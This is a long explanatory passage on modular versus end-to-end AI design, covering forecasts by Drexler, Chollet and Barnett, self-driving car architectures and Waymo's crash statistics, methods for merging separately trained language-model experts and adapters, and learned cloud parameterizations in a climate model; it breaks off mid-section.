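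Some of the best evidence for this view came from the forecasts of AI made of parts. Chollet noted that a network trained on both English-to-German and French-to-Italian translation does better on each pair than a network trained on that pair alone. Drexler described a Google system that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million coefficients, no more than a model for a single pair, and its performance was reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. If translation skills overlap that much, training a separate service for each pair wastes most of the effort.

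Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defends specialised parts with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern, while the problems people want solved share much structure, as the translation results show. Salatiello's stronger argument is about engineering, since the makers of a modular system can replace, add or reuse individual parts. This can help the people who maintain the system even if a single network scores higher.

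### What a general model costs

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued against separate services on the basis of cost. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a model from scratch for each task, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving. Automating all three would cost $3 trillion. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task would still cost $1 trillion, but all three would cost $1.002 trillion.

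The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much of the cost the tasks can share. If F is the cost of the general model, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and c the cost of training a model for one task from scratch, the general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

F / (c − a)

With Barnett's figures this is 1, so the general model is cheaper from the second task on. If adapting it cost $900 billion each time, it would not break even until the tenth task. Language models are much closer to the first case, since companies adapt them to new work for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

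Barnett did not expect specialised models to disappear. A large general model is expensive to run, so a company that only needs translation will want to adapt the model and then shrink it. But the specialised models would then come from a few general models and could inherit the same faults.

Drexler revisited the forecast that same year and conceded part of this. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This range also weakened his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complicated. But he held that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many narrow roles through extra training or instructions. He still saw no good reason to build a single powerful agent when a set of models with bounded tasks could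 do the same work.

This is a reasonable defence of bounded tasks, but it gives up much of the independence between parts. If a company uses the same model to write a contract and to check it, both roles rely on the same weights even though their instructions differ, so a misunderstanding of a legal term could affect both.

### When services train each other

A reader who commented on Shah's summary suggested a compromise. For example, a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator could all use the same language service and send their errors back to it. The language service would use those errors to improve the vectors it supplies to all of them. The services would keep their separate jobs and still get the benefits of joint training.

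Shah broadly agreed but saw a drawback. The vectors would become more and more specialised for communication between the services and harder for people to interpret, so the services would in effect develop a private language without anyone intending it.

Drexler's method of control would then lose much of its value. Engineers could still cut a connection or limit how many numbers pass through it, but they could no longer read those numbers to learn what information one service was sending another. One remedy is to train the services to produce a readable output as well. Self-driving cars are a good test of this remedy, because companies have put several designs on the road.

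### How a car decides where to go

The traditional software for a self-driving car is a chain of three modules. **Perception** turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. **Prediction** estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. **Planning** generates possible paths for the car, gives each a penalty for things such as risk, delay and discomfort, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

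Engineers test each step separately. If the car brakes too late for a cyclist, they can check the recorded list of objects. The cyclist may be missing from the list or listed with the wrong predicted path, or the planner may have had the right information and made a poor choice.

The chain's weakness is that the planner receives only the information the list has fields for. A pedestrian looking at a phone and one watching the traffic may both appear as "pedestrian, 1 metre from the kerb, standing still". Engineers can add a field for where people are looking, but only if they think of it. Training also counts all the perception module's errors equally unless engineers weight them differently, although misjudging a parked car on the far side of the road matters much less than misjudging the car ahead.

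End-to-end training replaces the list with vectors, compares the final path with the one a good driver took, and passes the error back through planning and prediction to perception. Perception can then learn to keep any information that helps the car drive well, including cues that no engineer listed. But nobody can tell from the vectors alone whether the network has missed the cyclist.

Engineers can combine the two approaches by adding up several errors during training:

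total error = path error + λ₁ × object error + λ₂ × prediction error

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the readable outputs count. If both are zero, nothing keeps those outputs accurate. Larger values keep them useful for tests but may make the driving worse. Even an accurate list of objects does not show that the planner used it, since the planner may have relied on other information in the vectors.

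### Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye

Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, one end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained the choice in 2025 with the example of a large puddle. A driver might briefly use the oncoming lane to avoid it if the road is clear and visibility is good. It is very hard to write down how to weigh the risk of using that lane against the inconvenience of the puddle, but human driving contains many examples of such trade-offs.

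Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines the two approaches. It said in December 2025 that one network combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, while a vision-language model handles rare scenes that call for general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle. Another network uses their output to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The networks exchange vectors, and training can pass error signals back through all of them. They also output objects and road layouts in a form people can read, and a separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

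Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has argued most strongly for keeping parts separate. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, object that a network trained to imitate people will learn what is common, even when it is wrong, such as rolling through a stop sign. Mobileye therefore puts explicit rules around its learned components. One of them sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

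d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear car speeds up at its maximum rate a for a reaction time ρ and then brakes at only a moderate rate b, while the front car brakes at its maximum rate B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. Ordinary code can use this distance to check any path that a learned planner proposes.

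The rule doesn't help if perception misses the car in front. Mobileye therefore uses one perception system with cameras and another with radar and lidar. If each missed one car in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss only one car in 100 million. That independence is doubtful, since heavy rain or an oddly shaped trailer could cause errors in both.

### Waymo's safety record

Of the three companies, Waymo has published by far the most data on driverless cars. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction for crashes with pedestrians was 93%.

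Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers from police reports and the miles people drive in each area, then applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without the correction, the human rate would be between 2.6 and 2.9, depending on how one removes it, and Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower.

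The result also depends on which cities are included. For Phoenix alone, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports a human rate of 1.98 and a Waymo rate of 0.58 up to the end of 2025, which is about 70% lower. Waymo's cars did about as well in Phoenix as elsewhere, but human drivers did much better there than in other cities.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made their own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, covering 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had crashes with injuries 81% less often than human drivers, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. But in Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than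 that of human drivers.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun credits these braking systems, which use small learned vision networks, with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. Even if they prevented 40% of all human drivers' injury crashes, the human rate would be 2.26 and Waymo's would still be 70% lower, so automatic braking can explain only a small part of the gap.

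Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A crash cannot injure anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. This probably makes Waymo's overall injury figure look better, but it cannot explain the reduction in pedestrian injuries.

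There is less evidence on the worst crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected for human drivers, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

### Why the record cannot settle the design question

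These figures are good evidence that Waymo's whole service injures fewer people than human drivers do in the areas where it runs, but they do not show which part of the service accounts for the difference. Waymo has detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and a limited operating area, and it changed its software during the years the figures cover.

Breaking the crashes down by type does little to explain why Waymo's cars have fewer of them. At intersections, the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. The difference might come from excellent prediction of other drivers, but it might equally come from sensors that cover every direction at once, or simply from never running a red light to save time.

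Comparing companies would be a worse way to test one network against several modules. Tesla's figures for its customers' cars come from trips on which a person watches the road and can take over, so they measure the driver and the software together. Most cars with Mobileye's technology also have a human driver, so neither company's miles can be fairly compared with Waymo's.

A fair test would use identical cars on the same streets and assign the software at random. It would also need a great many miles. If r₁ and r₂ are the two designs' crash rates per million miles, each design needs roughly

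7.8 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one design had Waymo's rate of 0.67 and the other halved it, about 70 million miles each would be enough. If the second design were only 20% better, each would need more than 500 million miles, nearly twice Waymo's entire record. Simulation is faster, but then the result depends on how realistically the simulated people behave.

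### The forecasts in late 2026

Chollet was right that learned and hand-written parts would work together. Language models now routinely call calculators and search engines and run ordinary code, and Waymo and Mobileye both put a separate check on a learned planner. Language models also assemble programs from existing software packages, but those packages consist mostly of ordinary code and seldom of the automatically collected learned routines he expected. Systems often need little data for a new task, as he predicted, but mainly because companies first trained a huge general network on enormous amounts of text, not because the systems reuse small routines.

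Many bounded services of the kind Drexler described now exist, and companies combine models into teams of agents. His forecast about pooled experience has held up especially well. Waymo runs about 4,000 cars, so a situation that one car would meet once in eleven years comes up about once a day across the fleet, and every car can benefit from the correction. But Drexler also expected separately trained skills to be the best foundation, and that has mostly turned out to be wrong. Barnett's account of a few general models with many adaptations is much closer to what happened.

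It is too early to judge LeCun's design as a whole. LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end looks weaker as those models continue to improve quickly, though LeCun was still making it in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). LeCun can reply that many of the gains come from systems that generate several answers and use a separate network or program to choose among them, which is a simple form of search. At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun said that even in the best case, researchers would be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years but would not have reached it.

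Ngo and Shah were largely right about boundaries between learned parts. Tesla removed them, and Waymo now trains across them. Ngo also expected interfaces that people can understand to be very uncompetitive, but Waymo kept readable outputs alongside its vectors without any obvious loss of safety. The boundaries that have lasted best are those between a learned part and ordinary code that can check or overrule it. AlphaGo Zero already had this arrangement in 2017. It merged its networks but kept its search separate.

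## Language models assembled from separately trained parts

The parts of a language model exchange internal vectors that people cannot read, so nobody can write down what one part should send to another. This is one reason some forecasters expected models trained in one piece to beat modular ones. Since 2025, though, researchers, many at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, have assembled working language models from parts that different owners could train at different times, on data they never share. The parts work together because they start from the same trained model, and they work together less well the further training moves them from it.

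### A layer with several experts

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each vector separately. In a **mixture-of-experts** model, a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small **router** that sends each token to only a few of them.

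The router has one row of coefficients for each expert. It multiplies row rᵢ by the token's vector x, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score, sᵢ = rᵢ · x. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and the layer's output y is a weighted sum over the k experts with the highest scores:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the top k experts only

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks two. If a token's vector is (1, 2) and the router's rows are (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1), the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only experts 1 and 2 run on this token. If expert 1 returns (3, 0) and expert 2 returns (1, 4), the output is 0.64 × (3, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 4) = (2.16, 0.96). Some models first rescale the two chosen probabilities so that they add up to 1.

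Mixture-of-experts models are usually built to save computation, since a model can hold many parameters and use only a fraction of them on each token. Nothing in this design makes an expert specialize in a subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in an ordinary model of this kind and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. The words of a sentence about tax law go to experts throughout the model, so an engineer has no law expert to test or replace.

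### An expert for each data owner

Hospitals, banks and publishers hold text that could improve a language model, but they may be unable to share it. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe a way for them to contribute trained coefficients instead. The researchers first trained a public model with 7 billion coefficients on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy of this model.

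In every layer, the owner puts two copies of the public feed-forward network side by side to make a mixture of two experts. The owner trains one copy on private data (50 billion tokens in the experiments) and keeps the other copy and the attention steps frozen. The new expert can therefore lower the training error only by producing outputs that work when mixed with the public expert's and that the attention steps, which are the same for every owner, can use.

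Each owner also trains one row of the router. The row starts as an average of the vectors that a ready-made program assigns to samples of the owner's documents, so a row for mathematics starts close to the vectors for mathematical text. Training then adjusts the row in competition with the public expert's row, which stays frozen. Engineers can then merge the experts without further training by putting them all into one layer and stacking their rows into one router.

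This pairwise training leaves a gap. The maths row and the code row have each learned when to outscore the public row, but no training step ever compared them with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number bᵢ, the bias, to the score of each new expert, which then beats the public expert only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r(public) · x

Suppose a sentence about gardening gets a score of 2.0 for the public expert, 2.1 for maths and 2.2 for code. The maths and code experts would both rank above the public one, even though neither specialises in gardening. Adding a bias of −0.5 to their scores puts them below it. In a test with four experts, removing the bias lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8.

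For the full test, Shi and colleagues simulated seven private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The merged model has eight experts and 37 billion coefficients, and uses 20 billion of them on each token. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks, but this doesn't match their average scores, which rise from 42.4 to 52.4, or by about 24%. More than a third of this rise comes from mathematics, where the score went from 8.2 to 48.5. The merged model's 10.1% lead over Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier merging method, does match the average scores. Branch-Train-Merge runs whole models side by side and averages their probabilities for the next token.

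Further training on a single collection lowered the model's average score in every case, to between 29.5 and 41.8. The model trained on code, for example, lost much of its general knowledge. Merging the experts kept most of what each had gained and avoided these losses.

Most of FlexOlmo's success comes from training each expert beside a frozen copy of the public model. When Shi and colleagues left out this step in the four-expert version, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9, and the maths score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. A mixture of experts trained on all four collections together still scored higher than the best four-expert FlexOlmo, 51.5 against 47.8, but it used about twice the computing. With equal computing, joint training reached only 46.3.

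If an owner withdraws, engineers can immediately remove the expert, along with the coefficients trained on that owner's data. They can guarantee this removal without understanding the coefficients. Without the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on most other tasks. However, an expert that has been handed over can still reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and let it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use training methods with formal privacy guarantees.

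### Later training changes the shared coefficients

FlexOlmo covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. To make an assistant, developers usually continue with mid-training on text from chosen fields, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward when a program confirms the answer. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried FlexOlmo's freezing in these later stages and found that it failed.

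To call a calculator or a search engine, a model has to produce special tokens that mark the call. The coefficients that convert tokens to vectors and back belong to the shared part of the model. When Morrison and colleagues kept these frozen, an expert for tool use scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no such training. When they unfroze the coefficients, it scored 46.4. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the reward did not rise until they unfroze the attention steps as well. They suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can hold, whereas the later stages change how a model behaves, including which earlier tokens it takes information from.

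BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) unfreezes more of the model at each training stage. Mid-training changes only the new expert, fine-tuning can also change the token coefficients, and reinforcement learning can change everything except the anchor expert. The shared coefficients then differ between owners' versions, so BAR averages them. Finally, it trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from every field. Someone therefore needs access to a small part of every owner's data, which FlexOlmo does not require.

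Morrison and colleagues used BAR to add experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to an existing chat model with 7 billion coefficients. The overall score averages seven categories of test:

| Method | Overall | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Averaging weights, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Averaging weights, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
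| Retraining, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

BAR comes within 1.4 points of full retraining, but the comparison favors BAR because each of its layers has five feed-forward networks where a retrained model has one. BAR needs nearly all of them, and its overall score drops from 48.2 with four active experts to 36.8 with three. The chat score also fell from 48.9 to 38.7, although the frozen anchor was meant to preserve the original model's abilities. Retraining lowered the chat score by only about half as much.

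The practical advantage is easier maintenance. When Morrison and colleagues replaced an older code expert with one trained on newer data and retrained the router, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category moved by more than 2 points. They updated one part of the model much as programmers update one library in a larger program. In a conventional pipeline, the same update to the model means training on every field again.

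### Why averaging weights can destroy a model

Averaging is the simplest way to combine two models. It works only if coefficients in the same position do the same job in both. Take two versions of the mail filter, each with a hidden layer of two units, where x₁ counts sales words and x₂ counts familiar names:

filter A: h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, z = 3h₁ − 2h₂

filter B: h₁ = x₂, h₂ = x₁, z = −2h₁ + 3h₂

Both filters compute z = 3x₁ − 2x₂, so they give every message the same score, but their hidden units are in opposite order. If an engineer averages their coefficients, each hidden unit becomes half of x₁ plus half of x₂, both output coefficients become 0.5, and z = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. A message with four familiar names and no sales words scores −8 with either original filter, but the averaged filter scores it +2 and sends it to the spam folder.

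When networks start from different random values, nothing aligns the order of their units. Copies of one trained model start with identical units, and brief further training usually leaves each unit's role largely intact. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small changes matter most at the very start of training.

Models that share a starting point can still become too different to average. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training the copies on different fields has this effect, which would explain the score of 6.5. BAR averages shared coefficients with little or no measurable loss, probably because it keeps them frozen during mid-training and lets them change only afterward.

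### Groups of experts that form during pretraining

With FlexOlmo and BAR, people decide in advance what each expert is for. Wang and colleagues instead let the experts specialize during pretraining, without labeling documents by subject. They assume that the tokens of one document mostly concern one subject. For each document, the router averages each expert's probability over all the tokens and keeps a pool of the d experts with the highest averages. It then selects every token's experts from this pool. The pool size d varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

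Developers usually penalise a model for sending too many tokens to a few experts. Calculating this penalty over only a few documents at a time spreads each document's tokens across different experts and can make training unstable. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many more documents at once, so that the load on the experts could balance out across subjects.

EMO has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. It has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active at a time. With all its experts, it does about as well as an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, or slightly worse (63.1 against 63.9 on nine multiple-choice tests, and 12.0 against 13.9 on school maths problems). Its performance drops much less than the ordinary model's when engineers keep only the experts that the router uses most for one subject, which they can identify from a handful of examples.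 With 32 of the 128 experts, EMO loses about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. With 16, the losses are about 3 and 15. In EMO, tokens fall into groups such as health, US politics and film reviews.

Wang and colleagues also trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but did not do as well as the group had by itself. EMO is also a small model, and answers about 43% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. The method may not work as well in models a hundred times larger.

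### Adding one adapter to another

An expert in FlexOlmo has billions of coefficients. A **low-rank adapter**, or LoRA, is a much smaller add-on. It leaves a table of coefficients W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, one such W has 2,304 rows and 768 columns, or about 1.77 million coefficients. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the adapter has 12,288 coefficients, less than 1% as many. Developers can easily exchange adapters this small, and many have hoped to combine them like plug-ins.

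Suppose one company trains an adapter B₁A₁ on medical questions and another trains B₂A₂ on finance, both for the same model. Someone adds both. For a vector x from a medical question, the result is

W′x = (W + B₁A₁)x + B₂A₂x

The expression in brackets is exactly what the medical adapter would give by itself. The last term is the interference, which disappears only if the finance adapter does not respond to x. Its training did not ensure that, because the finance company never saw a medical question.

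In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) hoped that adapters added together would usually interfere little with each other, because two independent directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. They trained adapters for maths, medicine and finance on GPT-2 Small and compared each sum of adapters with a single adapter trained on the combined data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. The sum's perplexity was 9.1% lower than the single adapter's for maths and medicine, but 4.5% higher for maths and finance, 27.6% higher for finance and medicine, and 49.7% higher for all three.

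The closer two adapters were to perpendicular, the better their sum did. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the models performed poorly, with a perplexity above 400 for maths and medicine even after training. The reasoning also has a gap, because perpendicular updates can still affect the same input. If one adapter maps the input (1, 0) to the change (1, 0) and another maps it to (0, 1), the two updates are perpendicular by this measure, but the second change is still applied in full whenever that input occurs.

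Adapters can also interfere with each other when their content overlaps, because adding them counts the shared content twice. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes a network that converts written instructions for an AI agent into adapters. In a text-based household game, the instructions for looking at an object under a lamp and for moving an object share some general advice. The agent succeeded in 21 of 31 lamp tasks with the lamp adapter alone, and in 20 with the sum of the two adapters. It succeeded in 25 when the researchers made separate adapters for the components of each text and included the shared ones only once. The sample is small, but other tests confirm that applying a good adapter too strongly does harm. On familiar kinds of task, the success rate was 44% without an adapter, 74% with one at 0.6 of its normal strength, and 23% at 1.2.

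### Two facts in two adapters

Combining adapters should ideally let a model answer questions that neither adapter covers alone. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that require two facts. One adapter learned who is married to whom, such as that Anna's husband is Ben, and another learned where people live, such as that Ben lives in London. The combined model was then asked where Anna's husband lives. In the main test, the names and cities were real but the marriages and homes were made up, so the base model could not already know the answers.

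With the two adapters combined, six base models of 3 to 70 billion coefficients answered between 1% and 9% of these questions correctly. For a much simplified model with a single layer, Chen and colleagues proved why adding adapters fails. If k is the internal vector of the prompt "Anna's husband", the smallest update that changes the model's answer to "Ben" is

ΔW = (new answer − old answer) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

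This update affects any other prompt in proportion to how much that prompt's vector overlaps with k. The question of where Anna's husband lives overlaps partly with the marriage prompt and partly with prompts about homes, so the model's output moves partly towards "Ben" and partly towards a city, without any step that finds Ben and then looks up where he lives.

A real model has many layers, and it can also write down "Ben" before it looks for a city. Chen and colleagues encouraged this by adding worked examples to the training data of both adapters. The examples used invented people and places, spelled out both steps in the answer, and contained none of the facts in the test. Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%.

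Variations on the experiment show that the adapters needed a common way of working through such questions more than any particular knowledge. Accuracy was still 12% or less when the examples left out the written steps, and between 9% and 35% when only one of the adapters was trained on the examples. It was between 43% and 92% when the examples never combined marriage with residence but combined each with some other relation.

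Chen and colleagues consider this a serious limit because developers must know in advance what kind of reasoning users will need. Adapters can also weaken a skill that the base model already has. A model specialised in mathematics solved 68% of a set of hard word problems without adapters. After the researchers added two adapters trained on easier versions of the problems, it solved 34% when they simply averaged the adapters and 27% when they used a routing method. The score probably fell because the base model normally writes short programs to do its calculations, while the adapters were trained on solutions in prose.

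### Training the connection between adapters

Instead of merely adding adapters, engineers can train a link between them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, place small tables G between the thin ones. With an old adapter 1 and a new adapter 2, the combined update is

ΔW = B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₁G₁₂A₂ + B₂G₂₁A₁ + B₂G₂₂A₂

Each A picks out features of the input, and each B turns features into changes of the output. If G₁₁ and G₂₂ pass features on unchanged and the other two are zero, the result is the plain sum of the two adapters. The READ method leaves G₁₁ unchanged, fixes G₁₂ at zero, and trains only G₂₁ and G₂₂. The new adapter can then use features that the old one detects, but cannot send its own features through the old one's B. READ first rewrites each adapter in a standard form, because many pairs of A and B have the same product. For example, doubling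 B and halving A leaves the product unchanged. Finally, engineers add ΔW to the base model, which then runs at its usual speed.

Li and colleagues added up to six skills, one at a time, to two small language models. In each of 32 such sequences, they compared the READ method with the best of fourteen other methods. READ scored higher in 24 sequences, and its average lead across all 32 was 0.073, where a perfect score is 1. It lost the other eight by small margins, all on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

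In another test, a single addition passed if it closed at least half the gap between simple averaging and retraining on the new task, while the old tasks lost at most 2 points on average and none lost more than 5. With READ, 72 of 92 additions passed. On BIG-Bench Hard only 6 of 17 did, because the gains on the new task were too small. Losses on the old tasks stayed within the limits even there.

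The design probably explains less of READ's lead than Li and colleagues claim. They argue that the standard form and the one-way link decide whether combined skills survive. But when they tried six combinations of these two choices, the final scores were all within 0.017 of each other, with overlapping margins of error. A likelier cause is that READ trains on examples from all the old tasks and the new one at every addition, which most of its rivals do not. Because it needs all these examples together, two hospitals that cannot share data could not use it.

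The one-way link does not fully protect the old skills, although Li and colleagues suggest it does. The term B₁G₁₁A₁ stays the same, but the model adds the new terms on every input, including inputs from old tasks. It retains its old answers mainly because training on old examples keeps these additions harmless.

### A common ancestor in place of a specification

Programmers can separately write parts that work together when a document specifies what will pass between the parts, such as a speed in metres per second. FlexOlmo has no such document for the vectors of 4,096 numbers that pass through it, and relies on the frozen public model to keep its parts compatible. Suppose the public model marks legal text with a particular direction in that vector space. The first layers produce that direction using frozen attention steps, and every owner trains an expert on vectors that contain it. All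 the experts can then respond to it in compatible ways, even though nobody knows it exists.

This arrangement is looser than a specification. Someone who receives a part can check it against a specification line by line, but must run an expert with its ancestor to find out whether the two still fit. A specification can also outlive the products that follow it, whereas in BAR a better anchor model makes every existing expert obsolete, and all the owners must train again. They depend on whoever publishes the anchor, as app developers depend on the maker of an operating system, but the anchor cannot improve behind an unchanged interface as an operating system can.

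Training parts from the same base model also doesn't guarantee that they will work together. The adapters for marriages and homes shared a base model but still failed when combined until they shared worked examples too. Parts may inherit unwanted traits from their base model, and tests of the individual parts can miss those traits.

### Taking a trained network apart

Companies already own many networks trained in one piece, so it would be useful to split these into parts. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) define what would count as a successful split of a network that sorts inputs into classes. They make one part for each class, and the combined answer is the class whose part scores highest.

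Their main condition concerns the 20% of inputs on which the original network is least decided between its top two classes. There, the parts together may disagree with the original on at most 10%. Overall accuracy would be a weak test, because most inputs are easy and hide changes in the difficult cases. The parts must also differ from one another. If Sᵢ is the set of units that part i uses, any two parts must satisfy

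(number of units in both Sᵢ and Sⱼ) / (number of units in either) ≤ 0.5

and each part must be at least 30% smaller than the original. Without these limits, anyone could pass by handing in several copies of the whole network.

One standard method for shrinking networks produced parts that disagreed with the original on only 1% of the difficult inputs but shared up to 99.4% of their units. Lee and colleagues' method keeps the coefficients fixed and learns which half of the units to keep for each class. It met all the conditions once, with a small language model that sorts encyclopedia entries into fourteen subjects. The parts disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the difficult inputs, and no two shared more than 36% of their units. The method failed with the same kind of model on news articles, where disagreement was 21%, and with two image-recognition networks.

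Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be split without changing their decisions, while vision models mostly cannot. One success in two language tasks and a single set of images are weak evidence for such a general contrast. The 36% overlap between the halves in the successful task also does not show that the network stores its knowledge of each subject in a different place, because two halves picked at random would share about a third of their combined units. The network may have had so many spare units that a well-chosen half was enough for any one class.

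EMO's separation came from a rule applied throughout pretraining. When Wang and colleagues introduced the rule only at the end of an ordinary model's training, some usable groups began to form, but they worked less well than those in a model trained with the rule from the start.

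## A learned cloud component inside a climate model

The parts of a climate model exchange temperatures, pressures and amounts of water in fixed physical units. These interfaces are much better than FlexOlmo's, whose experts exchange vectors that nobody can read or specify. Researchers have replaced some parts of climate models with neural networks that have the same inputs and outputs. Several of these networks did well on recorded data but crashed the simulation when they were connected to it.

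### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, called grid cells, and stores a single temperature, pressure and humidity for each. It advances in short time steps, and at each step it uses the laws of physics to calculate how air and heat flow between cells. In one common version of ICON, a German climate model, the cells are 80 kilometres wide and a step lasts 10 minutes.

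A thundercloud may be only a few kilometres wide, so the flow equations cannot represent it. ICON can also run with smaller cells of 5 kilometres, but that version has 256 times as many columns of air and needs 15 times as many steps, since each lasts only 40 seconds. That is nearly 4,000 times the work, too much for projections that cover a century. Scientists therefore keep the large cells and add formulas, called parameterizations, that estimate the combined effect of everything smaller. *climt-paraformer* (Wang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) lists cloud formation, radiation and convection (the rise of warm, moist air) among the processes that need a parameterization.

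These formulas are a major source of error in climate projections. To improve on them, researchers run a detailed simulation for a few weeks, average its results over large cells, and train a network to predict the average effect of the clouds from the average state of the air.

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did this for cloud microphysics, the processes that turn water vapour into droplets, ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail) and back again. For each cell, their network takes in the pressure in pascals, the temperature in kelvins, and the amounts of six kinds of water in kilograms per kilogram of air. It returns seven rates of change, one for the temperature in kelvins per second and one for each kind of water in kilograms per kilogram per second. ICON multiplies each rate by the length of the step, Δt, and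 adds the result to the stored value:

m(t + Δt) = m(t) + Δt × rate

Suppose a cell contains 0.0002 kilograms of cloud water per kilogram of air and the network returns a rate of −3 × 10⁻⁷ per second. After 600 seconds, the cloud water has fallen by 0.00018 to 0.00002. Other parts of the model use the new values to calculate radiation, turbulence and wind, and the results become the network's input at the next step. A ten-year simulation repeats this loop about 526,000 times.

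Only an in-system test includes this loop, in which the network's errors become part of its own later inputs.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the module adds an error of 0.001 at every step, and the rest of the loop multiplies the error already present by a factor g:

new error = g × old error + 0.001

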